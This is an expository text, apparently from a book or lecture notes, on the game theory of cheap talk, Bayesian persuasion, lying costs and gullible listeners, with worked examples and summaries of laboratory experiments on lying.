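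A listener that knows the speaker's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule has beliefs that average out to its prior. Write $\mu_0(\theta)$ for the prior probability of state $\theta$ and $\mu(\theta \mid m)$ for its probability after message $m$. Then

$$\sum_m P(m)\,\mu(\theta \mid m) = \sum_m P(m \mid \theta)\,\mu_0(\theta) = \mu_0(\theta)$$

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the message probabilities in any state add up to 1. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a set of beliefs with this property Bayes plausible. They also prove the converse, that for any Bayes-plausible set of beliefs there is a reporting rule that produces it, so Bayes' rule places no other restriction on how a speaker can change a listener's beliefs.

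One speaker from the previous section always says "right" when the gold is on the right and chooses a word at random when it is on the left. The listener hears "right" three times in four and then gives the left door a probability of 1/3. The rest of the time it hears "left" and is certain the gold is on the left. The average probability it gives the left door is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, which equals the prior. A message can therefore move the listener away from the truth on one occasion, but only if some other message would have moved it the other way.

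A stronger result holds within each state. When the gold is on the left, this listener's probability for the left door is 1/3 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2/3. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu(\theta \mid m) \,\big|\, \theta\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mu(\theta \mid m)^2\big]}{\mu_0(\theta)} \ge \mu_0(\theta)$$

because the average of a squared quantity is at least the square of its average. Whatever the truth is, hearing the speaker raises the listener's average confidence in it or leaves it unchanged.

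The listener's average payoff can't fall either, since it could always ignore the message and act on its prior. In the rival's game the two payoffs add up to 1, so the rival can't gain from any message strategy that the listener knows. Under Sobel's general condition, the listener can learn the state only if some other action would be no better for either of them than the one the listener would take if it knew the state. He remarks that, naively, this rules out communication with enemies.

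Sobel adds that, besides the two sides having something in common, the speaker's preferences over the listener's actions must vary with what the speaker knows. A job applicant who wants the highest possible wage whatever his ability would always send the message that brings it, so employers would learn nothing from the message. A friend in the two-door game meets this condition because it wants a different door opened in each state.

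### Partial conflict: truth in coarse pieces

Most speakers are neither friends nor rivals. Sobel and Crawford considered a speaker that wants the listener's action to follow the state, but always a little higher than the listener would like. Imagine an engineer who knows the right budget for a project and a manager who sets it. The right budget $\theta$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, in millions of dollars. The manager chooses a budget $a$, and the payoffs are

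$$U_{\text{listener}} = -(a-\theta)^2, \qquad U_{\text{speaker}} = -(a-\theta-b)^2$$

The manager wants $a = \theta$ and the engineer wants $a = \theta + b$. The manager knows the engineer's bias, $b$.

Full honesty is not an equilibrium for any $b$ above zero. If the manager believed every figure, the engineer would add $b$ to each one. A manager who expected this would subtract $b$, so the engineer would add $2b$, and so on.

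In equilibrium, the engineer reveals only which of several intervals contains $\theta$, and the manager sets the budget at the middle of that interval. Let the cut points be $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_N = 1$. An engineer who sees exactly $t_i$ must be indifferent between the budgets on either side, so its ideal budget has to lie halfway between them:

$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

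Rearranging gives

$$(t_{i+1}-t_i) = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b$$

Each interval is longer than the one below it by $4b$. The lengths add up to 1, so the first interval has length

$$\ell_1 = \frac{1-2bN(N-1)}{N}$$

as Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, also set out. An equilibrium with $N$ intervals exists only if this length is positive.

For $b = 0.05$ and three intervals, the first interval has length 0.4/3, or about 0.133. The next two have lengths of about 0.333 and 0.533, so the cut points are near 0.133 and 0.467. With four intervals, the first would have a length of −0.05, so three is the maximum. The manager responds to the three messages with budgets of about 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733.

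These gaps stop the engineer from exaggerating. If the right budget is 0.3, the engineer would like 0.35, but the middle message brings 0.3 and the top one brings 0.733, which is far too much even for the engineer. High claims have to be vaguer than low ones because the engineer is tempted only to overstate, and a vague claim makes it hard to ask for slightly more.

The engineer need not lie in this equilibrium. It can say "between 0.133 and 0.467", which is true but incomplete. The manager would learn just as much if the engineer instead named a random figure from the right interval, though nearly everything the engineer said would then be literally false.

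Communication becomes coarser as the bias grows. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) states that two messages require a bias below 1/4, three below 1/12 and four below 1/24. The table shows the most informative equilibrium at several levels of bias.

| Bias $b$ | Most intervals | Cut points | Manager's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
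| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form under much weaker assumptions, not just with these payoffs, though the increase of exactly $4b$ is special to this case. Their proof contained mistakes, which *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired without changing the theorem.

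The engineer also suffers from the manager's distrust. Its average loss is the manager's average squared error plus $b^2$, so at $b = 0.05$ it loses about 0.018 in the three-interval equilibrium, compared with 0.0025 if it could bind itself to tell the truth. The engineer would therefore promise to be honest before seeing $\theta$, but would want to break that promise afterwards.

### When the speaker can commit to a rule

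Kamenica and Gentzkow ask what a speaker could achieve if it could keep such a promise. Their speaker publicly chooses a reporting rule before learning the state, and then has to report whatever the rule produces.

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt. With no further evidence she always acquits. If an investigation revealed the truth every time, she would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor instead designs an investigation that always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and gives it for an innocent one with probability 3/7. The judge hears "guilty" with probability

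$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6$$

and the probability of guilt is then 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. This is just enough for her to convict, on the assumption that she resolves ties in the prosecutor's favor. She convicts 60% of the time although she knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty.

The judge has no false beliefs about how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and her beliefs still average out to the prior, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor gains because her verdict switches from acquittal to conviction at 0.5. He raises her belief to exactly 0.5 as often as possible. The rest of the time it falls to zero, which doesn't hurt him because she would have acquitted anyway. She gains nothing, because her verdict is correct 70% of the time with or without the investigation.

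The scheme fails if the prosecutor can misreport the result. He would then say "guilty" every time, so the judge would learn nothing and always acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow think commitment is realistic where the law or a public procedure enforces it. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused, and drug companies must register the design of a trial before they collect data. The speaker may even conceal some results, as long as those it reports are verifiable.

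Commitment would not help the rival in the two-door game. The listener always opens the door it thinks is more likely to be right, so the rival wins only when the other door is right. The chance of that is highest when the listener knows nothing, so the rival's best rule is to reveal nothing. The biased engineer would instead commit to full disclosure.

*Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an example by Lipnowski and Ravid that also shows the value of commitment. If we set the example in a shop, a salesman earns 1 if the customer buys product A, 2 if she buys product B and nothing if she leaves. Only one product suits her, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The right product is worth 4 to her, the wrong one 0 and leaving 3, so she leaves if she gets no advice.

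Suppose the salesman always recommends B when B suits the customer, and recommends B a third of the time when A suits her. When he recommends A, she is certain that A suits her and buys it. When he recommends B, she is 75% sure that B suits her, which makes her indifferent between buying it and leaving. If she buys it half the time, the salesman earns 1 from either recommendation and has no reason to change his pattern. (Sobel's argument about the job applicant assumes that the listener never randomizes.) If the salesman could commit to the same pattern, she could buy B every time he recommended it, and he would earn 5/3 on average.

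Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker with commitment gains at least as much as it would in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior. The gain with commitment is therefore an upper bound on what a speaker can gain by lying to a Bayesian listener that knows the speaker's strategy.

### Too many equilibria

Commitment also removes babbling, because the speaker's chosen rule fixes what the messages mean. Without commitment, a cheap-talk game always has a babbling equilibrium and usually has others. With a bias of 0.05, the engineer and manager have one equilibrium with three intervals, one with two, and a babbling one in which the engineer's messages convey no information. To predict how much the engineer will reveal, a theorist needs a reason to choose among them.

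Economists usually pick the equilibrium with the most intervals, since both sides expect to do better in it. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, find this reason unconvincing because the speaker already knows the state when it talks. An engineer who sees $\theta = 0.45$ wants a budget of 0.5, which is what the babbling equilibrium would produce.

In games where the choice of message directly affects the speaker's payoff, theorists often rule out equilibria by restricting what the listener may believe after an unexpected message. These methods don't work here, because a babbling speaker can choose among all the messages at random without lowering its payoff, so no message is unexpected.

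Joseph Farrell proposed in 1993 that the listener should believe a new message if the speakers it describes, and no others, would gain from being believed. This rule works well in the two-door game. Suppose a friend and a listener are babbling, and the friend says "the gold really is on the left". The friend would gain from being believed only if it sees gold on the left, so the message is believable and the babbling breaks down. A rival would gain from the same message only if it sees gold on the right, so the listener has no reason to believe it.

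Farrell's test is too strict for the budget game, where it eliminates every equilibrium whenever there is more than one. In the three-interval equilibrium above, an engineer whose project needs more than about 0.756 could say so. If the manager believed it, she would set the budget at 0.878 instead of 0.733, and all the engineers above that threshold, and no others, would prefer the change. The announcement is therefore credible by Farrell's standard, so the equilibrium fails his test.

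Chen and colleagues propose a milder test, called "no incentive to separate". The speaker in the lowest state must do at least as well in the equilibrium as it would by proving the state. With a bias of 0.05, an engineer who sees $\theta = 0$ wants a budget of 0.05 and would get 0 by proving the state, which is 0.05 too little. The three-interval equilibrium gives the engineer 0.067, which is closer. The two-interval equilibrium gives 0.2 and babbling gives 0.5, so both fail. In this model, only the most informative equilibrium ever passes. Chen and colleagues also show, for strategies in which higher states lead to higher messages, that the test follows from adding a small chance of honest speakers and naive listeners, or a small cost of lying, and letting that chance or cost shrink to zero.

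Other proposals rely on how players reason or learn. In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) also require higher states to go with higher messages. Under a standard condition, repeatedly deleting dominated strategies then leaves a single equilibrium, and players who keep adjusting to each other's last move also reach that equilibrium. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) offers a criterion that gives the intuitive answer in several of Farrell's examples, including one where Farrell's own test rejects babbling even though it is the only equilibrium.

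Learning doesn't always lead to an equilibrium. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replaced the biased speaker with a simple reinforcement-learning program that adjusts its messages according to the payoffs they bring. The listener always knows the program's current strategy and responds optimally. They prove that no stable outcome exists, so the interval equilibria can't last. In their simulations, the program used one message for all states above a threshold. Below it, the program nearly revealed the state but kept inflating its reports, and the listener kept adjusting. The program and the listener both did better than in the best equilibrium of Sobel and Crawford's model. This result depends heavily on the listener knowing the current strategy, since a slower listener would believe some of the inflated reports.

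Even finding the equilibria can be hard. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) shows that deciding whether a cheap-talk game has an equilibrium that gives the speaker a high payoff is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

### Lies that work again and again

A strategic listener can fall for lies if it doesn't know which type of speaker it faces. Suppose 70% of speakers in the two-door game are friends and 30% are rivals. If friends tell the truth and rivals lie, the named door holds the gold 70% of the time, so the listener should open it. Every rival's lie then succeeds, and nobody has a reason to change. If friends make up less than half of the speakers, the listener should open the other door instead. Speakers would then have a reason to change what they say, so only babbling remains.

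The listener in this equilibrium knows how often speakers lie, and following their advice still raises its average payoff from 0.5 to 0.7. The rivals' lies work because the friends' honesty makes advice worth following on average. Once the listener catches a particular rival in a lie, it knows that speaker's type, and the rival's words become worthless to both of them.

The baseline therefore can't explain a known rival that keeps fooling the same listener, or a population in which most claims are false and people still act on them. It also gives a known rival no reason to prefer a lie to the truth, since each earns it 0.5. It doesn't fit the experiments that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review either, in which people with biased interests often reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows. In these cases, either speakers tell the truth when a lie would benefit them, or listeners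 believe a speaker that a strategic listener would ignore.

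## Sincere speakers and the cost of lying

In the baseline model, speakers are honest only when honesty serves their goals. Even the friend in the two-door game would name the empty door to a listener that did the opposite of what it heard. To model sincere speakers, theorists can instead assume that some speakers always report what they believe, or they can give lying a cost, so that a speaker lies only when it gains more than the lie costs.

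These speakers behave alike until the incentives change:

| Change | Honest by disposition | Pays a cost for lying | Shares the listener's interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stakes double | still honest | lies if the gain now exceeds the cost | still honest |
| The speaker comes to prefer the empty door | still honest | lies if the gain exceeds the cost | lies if it expects to be believed |
| The listener stops paying attention | still honest | tells the truth, to save the cost | has no reason to prefer either word |

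### A share of honest speakers

Suppose a share $s$ of the speakers in the two-door game always name the true door and the rest are rivals. The listener is strategic and knows $s$, but can't tell which kind of speaker it faces. If rivals lie with probability $\ell$, the named door holds the gold with probability

$$s + (1-s)(1-\ell) = 1-(1-s)\,\ell$$

When $s$ is above one half, this probability stays above one half even if every rival lies. Every lie therefore succeeds, as it does when most speakers are friends.

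When $s$ is below one half, rivals can't always lie or always tell the truth, for the same reasons as a known rival. They have to lie just often enough to leave the listener indifferent, which means that half of all messages are false:

$$(1-s)\,\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \ell = \frac{1}{2(1-s)}$$

With $s = 0.2$, rivals lie 62.5% of the time. The listener opens the named door half the time, which leaves the rivals indifferent too.

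| Share of honest speakers | Rivals lie | Messages that are true | Rival's payoff | Listener's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 62.5% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 80% | 1 | 0.8 |

Honest speakers make the rivals lie more. When less than half of the speakers are honest, the extra lies exactly cancel the extra truths, so the listener gains nothing from the honest speakers. Once the honest share passes one half, a rival's payoff jumps from 0.5 to 1. A rival benefits from lying only because enough other speakers are sincere for the listener to act on what it hears, so the rival would be worse off if the others started lying too.

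Friends can also babble, but speakers who are honest by disposition can't, because they name the true door even when nobody listens. If most speakers are honest in this way, a listener would be wrong to ignore the messages, so babbling is no longer an equilibrium. Swapping the meanings of "left" and "right" is no longer an equilibrium either.

The two-door game makes a small number of honest speakers look more useless than they usually are. Go back to the engineer who asks a manager for a budget between 0 and 1 million dollars, and suppose that 20% of engineers are honest while the rest want the largest budget they can get. Without the honest engineers, the manager would ignore every request and set the budget at 0.5. With them, there is an equilibrium in which she believes every claim up to a ceiling $\bar a$ and answers every higher claim with $\bar a$. The dishonest engineers spread their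 claims over the range above the ceiling, so that the average need behind each of those claims is exactly $\bar a$. This requires

$$0.2 \times \frac{(1-\bar a)^2}{2} = 0.8\left(\bar a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The left side measures how far the honest engineers' larger projects exceed the ceiling, and the right side measures how far the dishonest engineers' projects fall short of it on average. The solution is $\bar a \approx 0.528$. The manager grants a request for 0.3 in full and grants 0.528 when asked for either 0.6 or 0.9. Low claims stay credible because no dishonest engineer wants to make one, whereas a rival in the two-door game can benefit from saying either word.

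Ying Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, obtains the same exaggeration and skepticism in a model that also allows for listeners who believe everything. Her strategic listeners may respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action, because a speaker who wants a high action would make such a claim only to influence the listeners who take it at face value.

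Honest speakers also use every message, so the theorist doesn't have to specify what the listener would believe after a message that nobody sends. In an earlier version of Chen's model, based on the budget game, only one equilibrium remained in which speakers send higher messages in higher states.

### Putting a price on a lie

A speaker who never lies is the extreme case of one who finds lying costly. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, studies a speaker who incurs a fixed cost $c$ whenever the literal meaning of its message is false. Most of the paper concerns a speaker who talks to many listeners in turn. In the two-door game, the rival would earn 1 if the listener opens the empty door and lose $c$ if it named that door. Pei calls a speaker ethical if the cost of lying outweighs the benefit, which here means $c > 1$. An ethical rival tells the truth even to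 a listener that is sure to believe it.

A smaller cost, if the listener knows it, makes the listener more trusting without making the rival more honest. Suppose $c = 0.4$. If the listener ignored the rival, the rival would tell the truth to save the cost, so the listener would do better to believe the rival. If the listener always believed the rival, the rival would lie. In equilibrium the rival still lies half the time, but the listener now opens the named door 70% of the time. A lie earns the rival 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 on average, and the truth also earns 0.3, because the listener opens the other door 30% of the time. The rival's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the listener's stays at 0.5.

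The costs of lying help the listener when they vary enough from speaker to speaker. Suppose all speakers are rivals, their costs are spread evenly between 0 and 4 dollars, and fooling the listener is worth 1 dollar. The quarter of speakers with costs below 1 dollar lie, the rest tell the truth, and the listener believes everybody. If fooling the listener is worth 2 dollars, half of the speakers lie. At 3 dollars, the share of liars is still one half, because the listener starts to open the other door one time in six. That lowers the average gain from a lie to 2 dollars, which exceeds the cost for only half of the speakers. Raising the stakes therefore increases lying until half of the speakers lie, after which it makes the listener less trusting.

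### Why everyone exaggerates

When the state is a number, a speaker can tell a small lie or a large one. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a cost that grows with the size of the lie to the model of Sobel and Crawford. In the budget game, the engineer sees the right budget $\theta$, reports a figure $r$ and receives a budget $a$. Its payoff is

$$U_{\text{speaker}} = -(a-\theta-b)^2 - k\,(r-\theta)^2$$

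where $b$ is the engineer's bias and $k$ measures how costly it is to lie. With $k = 0$ this is cheap talk. Kartik's general version requires only that the truth is the cheapest report and that each further step away from it costs more than the last. The cost might be a penalty after an audit, the time a manager spends cooking the books, or plain dislike of lying.

If the manager believed every figure, an engineer who exaggerated by a small amount $\varepsilon$ would gain about $2b\varepsilon$ and lose only $k\varepsilon^2$, so every engineer would exaggerate a little. The manager expects this and marks the figures down. An engineer who reported the truth would be marked down too and get less than the project needs, so each engineer has to exaggerate to be understood correctly.

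Let $\rho(\theta)$ be the figure reported by an engineer who needs $\theta$. For the manager to be able to work out $\theta$ from the report, no engineer may gain by imitating another who needs slightly more. This gives

$$b = k\,\big(\rho(\theta)-\theta\big)\,\rho'(\theta)$$

The left side is proportional to the benefit of a slightly larger budget, and the right side to the cost of the slightly larger lie needed to get it. If an engineer who needs nothing reports zero, the solution is

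$$\rho - \theta = \frac{b}{k}\left(1-e^{-k\rho/b}\right)$$

so the exaggeration starts at zero and rises towards $b/k$. With $b = 0.05$ and $k = 1$, an engineer who needs 0.3 million reports 0.35, and the manager grants 0.3.

This has to break down near the top, because nobody can report more than 1. An engineer who needed 0.95 would already report 1, leaving no higher report for anyone who needed more. Kartik proves that, however costly lying is, the manager can't distinguish all the engineers if higher needs go with higher reports. He concentrates on equilibria in which speakers in low states reveal their states and speakers in high states all make the highest claim. In the example, the cutoff is about 0.931. An engineer at the cutoff is indifferent between reporting 0.981 to receive 0.931 and reporting 1 to receive 0.966, because the added cost of the larger lie cancels the gain from the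 larger budget. Everyone who needs more than 0.931 reports 1. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) showed that if reports had no upper limit, all the engineers could reveal their needs, even with a very small cost of lying.

The manager benefits greatly from the engineer's reluctance to lie. Her average squared error is about 0.00003, compared with 0.016 in the best equilibrium without lying costs. It is also lower than if she let the engineer set the budget, which would give her a squared error of $b^2$, or 0.0025. Under cheap talk she should delegate the decision whenever the bias is below 1/4, but Kartik finds numerically that once $k$ reaches 1/4, she should keep it at every level of bias.

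Lying costs also allow communication where cheap talk would convey nothing. If $k = 1$, an engineer with a bias of 0.3 reveals the exact figure for every project that needs less than about 0.6 million. The reports become less informative as $k$ falls, and when $k$ is 0.05 or below, every engineer claims the maximum, so the reports convey nothing.

Nearly all the engineers below the dividing point are lying by Sobel's definitions, but the manager learns the truth from each of them. The engineers suffer for their lies and get the budget she would have granted if she could see $\theta$ herself. They would all be better off if they could agree to stop, but each would do worse by stopping alone. Kartik compares this with Spence's signaling model, in which people pay for education that does nothing except show employers how able they are. He also suggests that his own model explains why stock analysts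 give inflated recommendations on companies that do business with their employers. In his terms, paying analysts for accuracy raises $k$.

Engineers might try to avoid the cost by saying nothing or by giving a range. Kartik extends the model to cover both for speakers who always want to seem as high as possible. Silence has no cost, and the cost of a vague claim can depend on its most favorable reading, so an engineer who needs 0.3 can say "between 0.2 and 0.6" without lying. The listener treats silence as coming from the lowest state and a range as if it were its lowest number, so vagueness gains the speaker nothing. These equilibria approach babbling as $k$ shrinks to zero and full disclosure as $k$ grows without limit, which is the standard result for speakers who can withhold information but can't lie.

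### Whether people pay to be honest

Evidence that people dislike lying comes mainly from laboratory experiments. In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) had pairs of people, a speaker and a listener, play a game with two options. Only the speaker knew how much each option paid. The speaker sent a message saying which option would earn the listener more, and the listener, who had no other information, chose one. In every version, the option that earned the speaker more earned the listener less. In a control condition, people chose between the same options themselves, without sending a message.

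| Speaker's gain from the worse option | Listener's loss | Speakers who lied | People who chose the selfish option directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

In each version, far fewer people chose the selfish outcome when they had to lie to get it than when they didn't. Because the money at stake was the same, the gap is evidence of a cost of lying. People also lied less when the lie hurt the listener more, and more when they stood to gain more, as a speaker who weighs gains against costs would.

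Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik later argued that the data fit a simpler explanation. Dividing the third column by the fourth gives 55%, 40% and 58%, the approximate share of people willing to lie among those who wanted the selfish outcome. Chance could explain the differences between these shares. Perhaps some people never lie, and the others lie whenever they prefer the result. Consequences would then affect how many people want the selfish outcome but not who is willing to lie for it, and fixed honesty would describe people better than a finely graded cost of lying.

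Other experiments remove the listener. Participants roll a die or toss a coin in private, and the researcher pays them according to the result they report. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but the researcher knows how the reports should be distributed if everyone is honest. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 such studies, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. It put the reports on a scale from −1 for the lowest-paying result to 1 for the highest, so that honest reports would average 0 and a population that cared only about money would average 1. The actual average was 0.234. In a coin toss, that would mean about 23% of the people who saw the losing side reported the winning one.

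The amount at stake made no difference, even though the most a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars. A fixed cost of lying doesn't fit this result well, because a larger prize should tempt more people. The reports also don't suggest that people are either completely honest or completely selfish. Abeler and colleagues found that in nearly all the die experiments, participants reported the second-highest number more than one time in six, so some of them lied without claiming the maximum. In experiments with repeated coin tosses, fewer than one person in 20 reported the winning side every time.

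A cost that grows with the size of the lie would explain why people tell partial lies. Lundquist and colleagues (2009), in *The aversion to lying*, found direct evidence of such a cost in an experiment where sellers described their own skill to buyers. Sellers were more reluctant to tell big lies than small ones, and more reluctant to lie when the message was a strong promise. They lied least when they could write messages in their own words. But a person who reports a five might be avoiding a six because it looks suspicious. Abeler and colleagues compared a wide range of explanations and concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. Kartik's model leaves out the second motive, because its lying cost doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the speaker.

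*Incentives and cheating* notes that higher incentives do increase lying in games like Gneezy's, where it may matter that the speaker has to think about how the listener will react and might care what the listener earns. In the two-door game, a rival also has to predict the listener's reaction and can harm the listener, so it is risky to apply results from dice games to it.

In experiments closer to the budget game, people exaggerate, but they also reveal more than the theory allows. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, tested whether the exaggeration came from limiting participants to sending a number, as experiments usually did. They let people write ordinary text and found that both patterns persisted. Kartik's model predicts both patterns, but so do models in which listeners are too trusting, so these results can't establish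 a cost of lying without the evidence from the private reports.

### Falsehood or harm

A speaker might dislike saying something false, or might dislike what the lie does to the listener. In his main model, Pei takes the first view, which he traces to Immanuel Kant, so the speaker dislikes lying even if the listener ignores the lie and no harm follows. He also solves a version in which the speaker dislikes a lie only if it hurts the listener, and his main conclusions still hold.

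Which view is right matters a great deal in the two-door game. Suppose a rival speaker dislikes harming the listener by any means, and feels a cost $h$ whenever its message sends the listener to the empty door. That outcome is worth $1-h$ to the rival. If $h$ is less than 1, the rival still prefers it and behaves like a rival with a smaller prize. If $h$ is greater than 1, the rival becomes a friend. Under this view, the dislike of harm brings the speaker's interests closer to the listener's, and there is no separate cost of lying.

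A penalty for false statements doesn't discourage half-truths, or truths told to a listener who will disbelieve them. A penalty for harm discourages these tricks as much as it discourages lies. However, it doesn't discourage lies that protect the listener, as a penalty for false statements does. For example, when a trap guards the gold, a speaker who wants to avoid harm will lie and name the other door, but one who wants to avoid falsehood will name the trapped door.

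Gneezy's experiment provides some support for both views. Speakers lied about half as often when the listener's loss rose from 1 dollar to 10, but people who chose the payoffs directly, without sending a message, also became less selfish, so much of the change reflects a concern for the other person that is unrelated to lying. People were also less willing to lie for the selfish outcome than to choose it directly, which is harder to explain by harm because the listener loses the same amount either way. Stronger evidence came in 2012, when Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy found that some people refuse to tell a lie that would leave both the speaker and the listener better off, even though a speaker who cared only about harm would tell it.

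## Gullible listeners and when a lie pays

If 70% of the speakers in the two-door game are honest, strategic and gullible listeners both open the door the speaker names, so a rival's lie fools them both. If only 10% of speakers were honest, the strategic listener would stop following the advice, while the gullible one would still follow it.

A trusting listener isn't gullible if its trust is correct on average. It sometimes makes mistakes by following the speaker's advice, but it would make more if it ignored the advice. A gullible listener doesn't adjust its trust to the speaker's motives, so an observer can identify one only by changing those motives and checking whether the listener's trust changes.

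### Why some listeners believe too much

The simplest kind of gullible listener believes whatever number it hears. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, call this listener fully naive. They also allow for partly naive listeners, who mark claims down because they know speakers may cheat them, but don't work out how much the speaker is exaggerating. For example, a manager might take 10% off every request, and an engineer who knows this can raise the request to offset the cut.

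Other listeners think carefully about their own payoffs but overlook the other side's incentives. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a betting game from an experiment by Isabelle Brocas and colleagues. Chance picks state A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the state is C, and player 2 learns only whether it is A. Each then chooses to bet or pass. If either passes, both earn 10. If both bet, they earn these amounts:

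| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

Suppose player 1 learns that the state isn't C. Betting would earn it 25 in state A or 5 in state B, an average of 15, which looks better than passing. But player 2 would never bet in state A, where it would earn nothing. If the bet goes ahead, the state must be B, and player 1 earns only 5. Player 1 should therefore pass unless the state is C. Player 2 can work this out, so when it learns that the state isn't A, it should expect a bet to go ahead only in state C, where it would earn 5. In equilibrium nobody bets, yet about half of the participants did. An offer to bet works like a message because it reveals something about what the other player knows.

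A third kind of listener reasons in coarse categories. In *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010), agents have correct but rough knowledge of how their opponents behave, and they adopt the simplest theory that fits it. Ettinger and Jehiel connect this with the fundamental attribution error from social psychology, the tendency to explain what people do by their character instead of their circumstances.

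To see how coarse reasoning can go wrong, suppose a speaker and a listener play the two-door game six times. The first three rounds are worth 1 dollar each and the last three are worth 10. Honest speakers make up 40% of the population. The rest are rivals, who tell the truth in the small rounds and lie in the large ones. A coarse listener correctly believes that rivals tell the truth half the time, but assumes that they are equally likely to do so in every round. After three true messages, it thinks the speaker is honest with probability

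$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5^3} \approx 0.84$$

The listener therefore expects the fourth message to be true with a probability of 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.92. The correct probability is 0.4, because rivals and honest speakers behave identically in the first three rounds, so those rounds give no evidence of which type is speaking. The rival gives up 3 dollars to win 10. After that, the listener knows it faces a rival and goes back to tossing a coin.

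A rival can therefore profit from a good reputation even in a zero-sum game, where a commitment to honesty would be worth nothing (Jehiel and Ettinger, 2005, *Towards a theory of deception*). In the experiment reported in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), speakers with opposed interests told the truth until the most important round and then lied about 25% of the time. This tactic earned more than any other that participants used. Most listeners who had not yet caught the speaker lying were no more cautious in the important round. A model in which three quarters of participants reason coarsely fits these results, while the standard equilibrium does not.

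A listener can also reason coarsely about the world instead of the speaker. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, study a listener who knows how likely each of two facts is but ignores the connection between them. A car buyer might know how many used cars have had one owner and how many have sound engines, without realizing that the two tend to go together.

A literal listener believes every lie. The coarse listener in the six-round game stops believing a speaker after the speaker's first lie, so the rival has to save its lie for a round that matters.

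### The two-door game with both types

Let $s$ be the share of honest speakers, as before, and $g$ the share of gullible listeners, who take words literally and open whichever door the speaker names. The remaining speakers are rivals and the remaining listeners are strategic. Everyone except the gullible listeners knows both shares, but no agent can tell which type it is facing. Lying carries no penalty, and each pair meets once.

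If strategic listeners follow the message with probability $t$, the probability that a randomly chosen listener follows it is

$$F = g + (1-g)\,t$$

A lie earns the rival $F$ on average and the truth earns $1-F$, so the rival should lie if $F$ is above one half. Strategic listeners should follow the message if it is true more than half the time.

Suppose first that $s$ and $g$ are both below one half. A gullible minority is too small to make constant lying pay, so rivals still have to mix, which requires $F = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Their probability of lying, $\ell$, is the same as without gullible listeners, because half of all messages must still be false for strategic listeners to be willing to mix:

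$$t = \frac{0.5-g}{1-g}, \qquad \ell = \frac{1}{2(1-s)}$$

With no gullible listeners, strategic listeners follow the message half the time. When 30% of listeners are gullible, the strategic ones follow it only 29% of the time, so listeners as a whole still follow it half the time. Both kinds of listener find the gold half the time, so the gullible ones do no worse than the strategic ones.

This protection disappears when $g$ exceeds one half. Even if every strategic listener opens the other door, more than half of all listeners still follow the message, so rivals always lie.

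| Shares | Rivals lie | Strategic listeners follow the message | Rival's payoff | Gullible listeners are right | Strategic listeners are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ and $g$ both below ½ | $\frac{1}{2(1-s)}$ of the time | $\frac{0.5-g}{1-g}$ of the time | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| $s$ below ½, $g$ above ½ | always | never | $g$ | $s$ | $1-s$ |
| $s$ above ½, any $g$ | always | always | 1 | $s$ | $s$ |

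With $s = 0.2$ and $g = 0.6$, the rival wins 60% of the time. Gullible listeners find the gold only when they meet an honest speaker, which happens 20% of the time. Strategic listeners find it whenever they meet a rival, which happens 80% of the time. Across all listeners, the success rate is 44%, lower than the 50% they would get by tossing a coin.

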